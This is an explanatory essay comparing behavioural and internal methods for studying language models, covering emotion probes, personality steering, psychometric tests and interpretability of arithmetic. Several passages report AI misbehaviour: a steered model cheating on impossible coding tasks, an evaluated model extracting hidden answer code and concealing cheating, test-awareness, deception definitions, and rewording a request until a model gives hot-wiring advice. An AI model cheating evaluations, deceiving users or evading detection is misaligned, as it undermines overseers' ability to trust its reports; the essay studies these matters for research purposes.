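# Studying AI systems by behaviour or by internals, and with human or data-driven categories

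## Two separate choices: where to look and where the categories come from

Researchers study the conduct of large language models in two broad ways. In behavioural observation, they work only with inputs and outputs, by running experiments, giving the model questionnaires, or reading records of ordinary use. In mechanistic probing, they measure or alter the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Either way, they need categories to describe what they find. Some researchers use imported categories, which they choose beforehand, usually from human psychology's lists of emotions, personality traits and values. Others use data-driven categories, which they name after finding patterns in the model's behaviour or internal activity.

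An exchange in April 2026 involved both choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compiled 171 words for emotions and searched Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, for a pattern of internal activity matching each one. They found such patterns, and strengthening some of them changed the model's behaviour. A critic who writes as "the AI psychologist" replied in a post called *The Anthropic Problem*, accepting the measurements but disputing the labels. The critic argued that an instrument built around human emotions will find human emotions in a system that has learned from human text. The critic wrote that if Anthropic had used a psychologist's tools instead of a neuroscientist's, it would have begun with behavioural observation, "letting categories emerge from the data rather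 than imposing them".

That reply combines two demands that can be met separately. Starting from behaviour is a choice about where to look, and letting categories emerge from the data is a choice about where the categories come from. Anthropic's researchers could have started from behaviour and kept all 171 words, for instance by asking people to rate the emotions they saw in Claude's replies. They could also have studied the model's internals and let categories emerge, because some methods sort internal activity into recurring patterns before anyone names them. Combining the two choices gives four kinds of study.

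| | Imported categories | Data-driven categories |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | A Big Five questionnaire: the model rates statements about itself, and researchers add up its scores on five human personality traits | Clustering of recorded conversations: a program groups similar replies, and people name the groups afterwards |
| **Internals** | An emotion probe: researchers choose an emotion word and find the internal pattern that goes with it | A sparse autoencoder: a second network learns a dictionary of recurring internal patterns without labels, and people or models name the entries afterwards |

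Doubts about human vocabulary are a reason to move one cell to the right of the emotion probe, from human to data-driven categories, while doubts about reading internal numbers are a reason to move one cell up, from internals to behaviour. *The Anthropic Problem* recommends both moves, even though it argues almost entirely from doubts about vocabulary and praises the internal measurements.

Specialists had drawn both distinctions before this exchange. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare studying neural networks through their outputs to behaviourism, the school that dominated psychology in the 1950s and explained conduct by stimulus and response. They compare studying networks' internals to the cognitive psychology that displaced behaviourism, and they regard the two approaches to networks as complementary. Among methods for studying internals,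 they separate those that use concepts chosen in advance from those that discover concepts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make the same division between researchers who take a network apart and ask what role each part plays and researchers who start from a role and look for the part that fills it.

### From human text to an assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two main stages in building a language model. In the first, pre-training, developers give the model the opening of a document and adjust its internal settings so that it better predicts what comes next. The documents are largely human writing, such as books, news articles, forum threads and computer code. Predicting them well takes more than grammar. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend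 her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model plausibly has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and weakening harmful ones. Marks and colleagues hold that this stage mostly refines a character from material the model already had, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their view explains.

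Both sides of the April exchange argue from this history. Anthropic's researchers expect a predictor of human writing to develop internal representations of emotions, since a frustrated customer and a satisfied one write different things. The critic finds the result unsurprising because human labels will fit a system trained this way to some degree, whether or not they are the best labels available.

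### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token, and a simple rule picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one weighted by the scores. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation starts again.

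A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, much as two numbers mark a point on a map. A direction is a line in that space, and how far an activation extends along it can indicate how strongly a concept is present. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, show how to find one. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of 406 fictional characters, among them Tony Soprano. The answers gave each character a score on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The researchers then recorded the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions in keeping with each character's description. For each trait and each layer they fitted the equation

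*s* = *w* · *a* + *b* + error,

where *s* is a trait score and *a* is the average activation over all characters with that score. The fitted weights *w* are the direction for the trait. Together with the constant *b* they make a probe: anyone can insert a new activation and read off an estimated score. Anthropic's emotion probes rest on simpler arithmetic, essentially the average activation over stories about one emotion minus the average over all the emotions.

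A direction can also be used for steering, in which the researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*r* during a run, where *r* is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes towards the opposite pole, for instance from extraversion to introversion. In Frising and Balcells's experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish once α went above about 0.4 or below about −0.4. Within that range, steering reliably changed which statements about itself the model picked from a list, but it had limited influence on open-ended writing.

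A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a concept. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, the model may not use that information, so a causal claim needs an intervention such as steering. They add that a probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined well enough to label examples. A sparse autoencoder does not have this limit because it learns its dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. A feature has no name until someone inspects the texts that activate it.

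Frising and Balcells also show, on a small scale, that the source of the categories matters even when researchers look in the same place. Besides fitting directions to trait scores, they computed the directions along which the activations varied most, without using the scores. At the last token of the prompt, these directions were almost at right angles to the trait directions. The largest variation might reflect wording or topic rather than personality, so this result doesn't show that the Big Five describe the model poorly. But two researchers with the same model and the same recorded activations could still describe them in almost unrelated ways.

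### Constructs and construct validity

Psychologists cannot observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from what people do and how they answer questions. They call such an attribute a construct. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), a study of the Big Five in language models, describes constructs as abstract properties that researchers define by how they measure them. Researchers usually measure personality with a questionnaire. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gives language models the 44-item Big Five Inventory, in which respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" on a five-point scale. The ratings are self-report, meaning what a system says about itself when asked.

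Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A person who agrees with the statement about talkativeness has presumably drawn on memories of talking. A language model may have drawn on how people in its training text answer such questions. If so, the score would describe those people, or a style of answering, better than it describes how the model behaves with users. *FATE-5* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that results depend on how the researcher conducts the assessment. Its own experiments therefore use different questionnaires for training and evaluation, and check both against dialogue. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) claims less for the scores. It applies seven human questionnaires, treats them as ways to elicit responses in separate domains, and gives no overall personality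 score.

The same question applies to probes. Part of the evidence that Anthropic's directions stand for emotion concepts rather than emotion words is that the stories used to build them had to avoid the emotion word and its synonyms. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests that safeguard with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur near each other. In one sample story for "desperate", a man faces arrest after losing his job and his wife has left him. The story avoids the forbidden word but contains many words that often occur near it. Averaged word vectors, used without a language model, reproduced the finding that the emotion can be decoded from such stories, and the vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of that result. Directions built from whole stories still did reliably better than directions built from single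 words. The test used new stories because Anthropic has not released the originals. It covers only decoding, so the steering results need a separate explanation.

### Two definitions of one word

A researcher can define a term such as "deceptive" by what a system does or by what produces that behaviour. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, defines deception by behaviour. An agent deceives if it tells the user something materially misleading about the task, its actions or the outcome, judged against the record of the whole run. The definition does not refer to intent, but it excludes honest mistakes and reliance on a corrupted tool result that the model had no reason to suspect. Leaving out a fact counts only if the model had that fact and its answer left the user with a false picture. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also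 leaves out intention, and borrows a functional account from research on animal behaviour, where scientists have similar doubts about what to attribute to their subjects.

Other definitions of deception also depend on the model's intentions and beliefs. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts a model as deceptive only if it deliberately tries to create or maintain a belief that it considers false. A fully mechanistic definition would go further and specify the internal process that makes an output deceptive.

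Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a case that behavioural and mechanistic definitions of deception classify differently. A system flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. On average, one run in four ends with a trade and no admission. Someone judging only by the record of that run can call it deceptive. But by a mechanistic definition the system never deceives, because it doesn't select the false report for its effect on the user, and the second coin would have landed the same way had there been nothing to hide.

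When a language model picks its next token by a weighted random draw, the draw acts something like the coins: a model whose scores strongly favour the truthful answer will sometimes produce a false one. Shkolnikov therefore looks at the scores before the draw and compares two falsehoods. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains from it, whereas confessing to a trade that never happened brings no corresponding advantage. If a model favours falsehood mainly in the first case, rather than equally in both, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to its preference.

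Much of this comparison can be made without looking inside the system. Over many runs of the coin-flipping machine, an observer would see that its reports match its actions half the time, whether or not there was a trade to conceal. So the way a term is defined does not determine which kind of evidence researchers use. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* uses a definition that refers to the model's own beliefs, but the evidence Shkolnikov describes is behavioural. It consists of lopsided errors on questions about whether one person can contact another under stated rules, and conflicts between a first answer and a later answer to a simpler question. Researchers who search the activations have to settle the definition before they start. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that deception need not involve lying, since a feint in sport deceives without any statement, and a probe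 trained on false sentences could miss deception of this kind.

An internal pattern can also be present without any outward sign. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the emotion study for general readers, reports that steering with the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed composed. Those cases count as desperation if the word is defined by the internal pattern, but not if it is defined by visible expression. "Misaligned" is also used in both ways, for a system that acts against its developers' wishes and for one whose internal goals conflict with those wishes. A model with such goals that behaves well throughout testing would be misaligned only in the second sense.

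### Mixed cases

The four cells are simplifications, and most studies combine them. Frising and Balcells studied internals, but the trait scores that gave their directions meaning came from questionnaire answers, which are behaviour. Every steering experiment changes a model's internals and measures the effect on its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues combined human and data-driven categories. They started with human emotion words, then used a clustering program to group the 171 resulting directions. They also computed the main axes along which the directions differed, and the two largest corresponded roughly to how pleasant and how intense people judge the emotions to be.

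Whether a category counts as data-driven also depends on whose data it came from. Psychologists derived the Big Five from data about people using factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlations among many measurements by a few underlying dimensions. The traits are therefore data-driven for humans but imported for a language model. Patterns found in AI systems can also be given names from human psychology. In *The Anthropic Problem*, the critic reports observing stable patterns in the behaviour of AI systems and calls them "temperament", but offers no data. If the patterns did come from observation, they would belong in the upper right cell, even though their name comes from human psychology.

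People still make choices that shape data-driven categories. Whoever clusters conversations decides which ones to record, what counts as similar and how many groups to ask for. Sharkey and colleagues describe a halfway case, Contrast-Consistent Search, which searches for an axis separating true from false statements without labels showing which are which, but someone still has to write the matching positive and negative versions. Sparse autoencoders need less preparation, but the choice of training text still matters. When researchers trained them on general text, the resulting dictionaries of features generally lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts had one. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that when people name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, they may read a familiar human idea into a pattern that the network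 uses for something else.

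## The case for studying behaviour first

Most researchers who would start from behaviour think that a description of what an AI system does should come first and is often worth having on its own, though they do not object to looking inside the system. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) sets out this position for algorithms of all kinds. It proposes a science that would study machines as biologists study animals, by watching what they do in the surroundings where they operate. At the time, the people who studied an AI system's behaviour were mostly the engineers who had built it, and they mostly checked whether it did its job. Rahwan and colleagues wanted researchers trained in experiments and statistics to ask wider questions, such as how dating algorithms are changing marriage.

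Rahwan and colleagues take their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour), who set out four questions that a full explanation of a behaviour has to answer. They adapt all four to machines, often using driverless cars as the example.

| Question | What it asks about a machine | A driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What produces the behaviour in a given setting? | A driving policy triggers a lane change, within the limits of the car's sensors and steering |
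| Development | How did this machine acquire the behaviour? | Engineers changed its software and hardware over time |
| Function | What does the behaviour do for the people who build, buy or use the machine? | Buyers may avoid a car that does not put its passengers' safety first |
| Evolution | How did earlier designs and copying shape the behaviour? | One software update can pass a change to millions of cars |

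The programme includes mechanism, so it has room for research on internals, and Rahwan and colleagues call for more of it. They complain that function and evolution get less attention. For example, if a driving habit is common because it helps sell cars, nobody could learn that from a car's neural network alone.

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, apply the idea to language models, which they treat as participants in psychology experiments. They put little trust in self-report, because answers about personality or morality change with the prompt. They prefer to give the model a carefully chosen problem, to which a model with a certain ability should respond differently from a model without it. A control then has to rule out other reasons for the expected response. They keep the vocabulary of human psychology, arguing that terms such as "intuition" can help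 to explain behaviour even if no pattern of activations corresponds to them. So they study behaviour with categories taken largely from human psychology, whereas the critic in *The Anthropic Problem* wanted the categories to emerge from the behaviour.

The *Large Language Model Psychology* sequence on the AI Alignment Forum also leaves room for observation without a fixed hypothesis. One of its posts, *Studying The Alien Mind* (Feuillade--Montixi, 2023), pairs experiments with field study of the kind Jane Goodall did when she lived among chimpanzees. In the post's example, a researcher asks a chat model trained not to give illegal advice how to hot-wire a car, rewords the request until the model answers, and then changes one element at a time, such as the location or the degree of panic. The model answers more often when the request sounds like a realistic emergency, a pattern that a larger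 experiment could then test. A researcher can restart a conversation with a model from any saved point and change a single word, whereas an animal may remember its last trial.

### Consequences, access and scale

Users see a model's outputs and never its activations, which is why Hagendorff and colleagues regard behaviour as what people ultimately care about. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the harm is the same whichever layer went wrong. This argument is strongest for harms that have already happened, or that happen often enough to measure. It is weaker for predictions, because a record of past answers supports a forecast only if the model later faces similar situations.

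Studying behaviour first is also practical. Companies keep the code, structure and training data of widely used systems secret, so outsiders can often observe only inputs and outputs, as Rahwan and colleagues noted in 2019. Anthropic's researchers could record the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because their company made it, but anyone with access to the model could run a behavioural test on it. Secrecy also causes problems for behavioural researchers. Feuillade--Montixi points out that a company can change the model behind its public interface without warning, or alter the text the model receives. An experiment may then fail to repeat for reasons that nobody outside the company can check.

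Behavioural methods work on models of any size. Hagendorff and colleagues consider this important because many interesting behaviours appear only in models with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2024 they judged that researchers often understood the internals of such models too poorly to predict what the models would do.

Some behaviour arises only when systems interact. In a flash crash, trading algorithms react to one another faster than any human could, and prices suddenly collapse. Someone could understand each algorithm completely and still fail to foresee the crash.

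### Why internal findings need a description of behaviour

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) complained that their field had acquired ever better tools for recording and manipulating neurons while treating behaviour as an afterthought. They still see interventions on neurons as a way to test causes, but they think behavioural work provides understanding and should come first in most cases.

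Research on mirror neurons illustrates the worry that Krakauer and colleagues raise. These cells in a monkey's brain fire both when the monkey achieves a goal by its own movement and when it watches another individual do so. Researchers inferred that the monkey understands what the other individual intends. Krakauer and colleagues say the researchers mistook an interpretation for a result, because they had not run a separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything.

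Naming a probe after an emotion can lead to the same mistake. Activity along a direction called "desperate" does not show that a model acts desperately, and researchers need a description of desperate behaviour before they can check. Anthropic's steering experiments partly met this need by measuring how often the model cheated.

Complete access to the internals does not remove the problem. Krakauer and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated video-game chip. They recorded activity across all its transistors and disabled some to see what would fail. Engineers already knew that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next, but none of the methods came close to recovering that design.

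The experiment was a hard test, though, because the "behaviour" was ten seconds of a game running without a player. Krakauer and colleagues would have started by studying the game itself, including what moves on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does. So the chip experiment shows that internal recordings yield little without a good account of the task, but leaves open how much they yield with one. With a language model, researchers can set a well-defined task before they look inside.

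The successful case is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark from the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that the nervous system could do this by delaying the signals by varying amounts and detecting which delays make them coincide. Later experiments largely confirmed his prediction in owls. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings and anatomy would have produced such a full explanation if nobody had first worked out what the circuit was for.

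### What mechanistic work has returned for its cost

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are harsher. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that more than a decade of work on mechanistic interpretability, costing millions of dollars, has returned roughly nothing. By "mechanistic" they mean tracing behaviour to particular neurons and circuits, which is narrower than studying internals in general.

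Their evidence is a list of methods that looked promising at first. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relies on, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months identifying a group of neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but their explanation held less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

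Hendrycks and Hiscott expect such failures because a large model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short will leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie. This reasoning is persuasive against a complete explanation of a model, but less so against a modest one, since a researcher who wants to know why a model refuses one type of request does not have to summarise everything else it can do.

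The best reply is *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), which answers sceptics in general. Potts argues that people designed and built neural networks, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, and biologists have not given up on those. He also argues that interpretability research has already helped produce better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image classifiers to find one that outperformed the best at the time. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text, led to better versions of another type of language model.

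These examples show that the work has produced results, but they concern performance. Potts concedes that progress on safety seems to have come mainly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people detected the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and conditions become more adversarial.

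Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend studying internals. They favour representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Hendrycks has used this method in his own research, and it is close to what Frising and Balcells did with personality traits. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument therefore mainly supports studying internals at a coarser level, and supports behavioural observation only indirectly.

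### A reflection test for language models

An experiment by Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, shows how machine psychology works in practice. They gave language models the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check an answer that springs to mind. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then

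*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10,

so *x* = 0.05, and the ball costs 5 cents.

A problem of this kind has a built-in control. Someone who trusts a quick intuition will tend to say 10 cents, whereas someone who is bad at arithmetic could give any wrong number. Counting the 10-cent answers separately from other errors helps to distinguish reliance on intuition from poor arithmetic.

Hagendorff and Fabi also used semantic illusions, questions with a false detail that readers tend to miss. The standard example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. The researchers then tested how firmly the models stuck to intuitive-looking answers.

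GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made errors strikingly like those people make. The newer and more capable ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them, so a behavioural finding of this kind holds only for the models the researchers tested.

GPT-3's errors have at least two possible explanations. The model may have used a shortcut resembling human intuition, or it may have repeated a wrong answer that often follows this question in human writing. Researchers can distinguish between these by writing problems with the same structure but different objects and prices. A model that memorised the old answer should at most repeat it, while a model that uses a general shortcut should give the wrong answer that the shortcut produces for the new prices. Even a model that uses the shortcut could have learned it from human mistakes.

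The disappearance of the errors is no easier to interpret. In their later review, Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that problems designed to challenge people may no longer challenge newer models, and that the test problems may have leaked into the training data. A third possibility is that the newer models wrote out more of their working. They also note that models reason better when the prompt includes "Let's think step by step". A chat model that sets up the equation before answering could get the price right even if its immediate guess would have been 10 cents. A researcher could check this by asking for only the answer. None of these checks requires access to activations, which is a point in favour of the behavioural approach.

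### Where behavioural tests go wrong

Hagendorff and colleagues say that many studies in their own field give models published psychology tests unchanged, so the models may already have been trained on them. They recommend using new wording, characters and actions, or a program that generates new problems.

Slight changes to a prompt's wording can also alter a model's answer significantly. Models tend to give extra weight to whatever comes near the end of a prompt and to favour words that were common in their training data. Researchers can therefore learn little about a model from a single prompt. They need many versions of each task, with the answer options in different orders, for personality questionnaires as well as puzzles.

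A poor result can mislead as easily as a good one. People who can add still make mistakes in easy sums, and a model may likewise fail because the test suits it badly. Feuillade--Montixi recalls an example from the primatologist Frans de Waal. Scientists once thought that humans were uniquely good at recognising faces, but they had mostly tested other primates on human faces. The primates did very well when researchers tested them on faces of their own species. A test designed for people may underrate a language model in the same way.

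A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with access to the model's written reasoning. It found that the model was considerably aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR does not report that this changed the model's conduct, so the finding shows that the risk is real but not how large it is.

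When a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour is harder to interpret than its bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that it did so fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed. METR says it could be more concerned about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to internal systems, which a conventional evaluation before release does not provide.

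Different mechanisms can produce the same output. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds, but they use different algorithms and different circuits. A researcher who only watched both animals turn towards a noise might wrongly conclude that they use the same method. More precise behavioural experiments sometimes reveal the difference. When people adjust their movements to a disturbance, their improvement can look like a single error-correcting process, but Krakauer and colleagues report that careful measurements of performance revealed several learning processes operating together. Even so, two systems that have behaved identically in every case tested may still differ in the next one.

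### One model, three time horizons

The definition of success can affect a behavioural result as much as any of these faults. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's news report on the evaluation, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

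METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs and calculated the time horizon in three ways.

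| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. The 270-hour estimate would mean it could do almost seven weeks of full-time human work.

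Each way of counting cheating attempts relies on an assumption. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that exploiting a loophole shows the same ability as doing the work. Leaving them out also affects the estimate, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model.

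METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Looking inside the model would not settle which figure to use, because that depends on what the figure is for. Activations might show whether the model was searching for a loophole, but not whether using one should count as success. A company that wants to know how much honest work it can delegate has reason to count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means has reason to count at least some of it as success. A program could derive categories from the data by grouping the runs by what the model did, but METR would still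 have to decide which groups to count as successes.

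## The case for looking inside

People who want to look inside AI systems are mostly worried about situations that earlier tests did not cover. The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that calling a system safe is a claim about inputs nobody has tried, and that this claim needs an account of how the system works as a whole. They recommend studying a trained network as biologists study an organism. Researchers would divide the network's behaviour into smaller functions, find the parts responsible for each one, and alter those parts to check.

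One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They say that nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers found neurons inside the model that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A behavioural tester could also have caught the flaw by sticking labels on fruit, but would have needed a reason to try it.

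Kästner and Crook's fullest example is an image classifier called InceptionV1. Chris Olah and his collaborators found a group of neurons in it that detects curves, spread over five layers and about 50,000 parameters. To check that the neurons were not just responding to a few familiar curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One researcher then used their explanation of the neurons to set the weights of a new network by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a short explanation can capture a large model, and this one covers only curves, but the rebuilt network is evidence that the explanation is right about that part.

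In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more concerned with deceit. He points out that developers set the conditions under which a model learns but do not design the resulting mechanisms, so nobody can check the design for a tendency to deceive. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is also unreliable, just as it would be to ask people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like an MRI scan for models, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

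As evidence of progress, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, and some of the searchers made good use of interpretability tools. So the tools can help, but the exercise doesn't show that they were needed to find the flaw. Amodei also warns developers against training a model directly on what a scan finds. The model might then learn to produce a clean scan, and the scan would no longer be an independent check.

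### Same answers, different mechanisms

The central argument for studying internals has five steps:

1. For almost any task, several procedures give the right answers on a given set of test cases.
2. Procedures that agree on every test case can disagree on other cases.
3. Testers cannot try every case that a widely used system will meet.
4. A good test record therefore leaves open which procedure the system follows, and so what it will do in some new cases.
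5. Studying the internals can help to identify the procedure.

For example, a program that had stored the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 would get every sum in that range right, and so would a program that could add, so no test within the range could tell them apart by their answers. But the program with the stored sums would have no answer to 100 + 1.

Something similar happens in trained networks. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) discusses a small network that Quirke and Barez had analysed. It could add five-digit numbers but failed on sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carried one has to pass through four more digits. Only about one in 22,000 random pairs of five-digit numbers needs a carry to go that far, so a test of a thousand random sums would probably not include any.

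Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, report a related weakness in how large language models add. A model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to choose each digit before it has written the digits that might send a carry. Baeumel and colleagues find that models predict the carry by looking only one digit ahead. With two numbers, this is enough unless the next column adds up to 9, because then the carry depends on digits further along. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the prediction is uncertain whenever the next column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues find that this shortcut works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more, as this reasoning suggests.

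Someone who knew only that a model was good at adding two numbers might have expected it to manage four, while someone who knew about the shortcut would have expected trouble. The main objection to this argument is that a behavioural researcher could also have found the problem by testing longer sums. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* accepts that correct answers do not reveal how a model gets them, but denies that this makes behavioural work inferior, because careful experiments can test for the pattern of mistakes that a particular procedure would produce. The paper adds that an internal part explains something only if researchers can show its effect on what the model does. The argument is therefore a good reason to add internal evidence to behavioural evidence, but not to replace one with the other.

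Internal evidence can also show that a model uses two procedures when the question assumed it used only one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This showed that the model used the intermediate step, but the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

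Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that an explanation of this kind must match the model's internal states as well as its outputs. If the explanation gives an intermediate state *s*ᵢ for each layer *i*, then *s*ᵢ should closely match the model's activations *x*ᵢ at that layer, for every input in the range under study. Two explanations of how a model got a sum right can therefore differ in quality, because one may describe steps the model never takes.

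### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues give an example of such a mismatch. To trace a calculation, they built a replacement model that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku but uses 30 million learned features in place of many of its neurons. They mapped which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. The tool is related to the sparse autoencoder and raises similar doubts about whether its features belong to the original model.

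For 36 + 59, the map shows two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. In it, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

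The estimate can be rough because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If *s* is the true sum and *e* is the estimate, then whenever

|*s* − *e*| < 5,

only one number has the right last digit and is close enough to *e*. An estimate of 92 rules out both 85 and 105. This procedure never has to record a carried one as a separate step.

When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the sum in this conversation too and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. However, Claude gave this answer in one word. If it had written out its working first, the written carry could have become part of the calculation.

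Behaviour alone would have pointed to carrying, since the answer was right and the explanation was plausible. Studying mistakes could help test this. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, and makes this mistake only in sums that need a carry. A bad size estimate could make the answer ten too low or ten too high, in any sum. Enough mistakes would favour one account over the other, but a model that is good at two-digit sums makes few of them. Timing the answers, as a psychologist might with a child, would not help either, because the model runs every sum through the same layers.

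The interventions provided more direct evidence. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 while the model worked on 36 + 59. The size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected if separate paths supply the two digits. The experiment gives weaker support to any detailed account of how the last digit changes. The 8 could be explained by 9 + 9 ending in 8, but when the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

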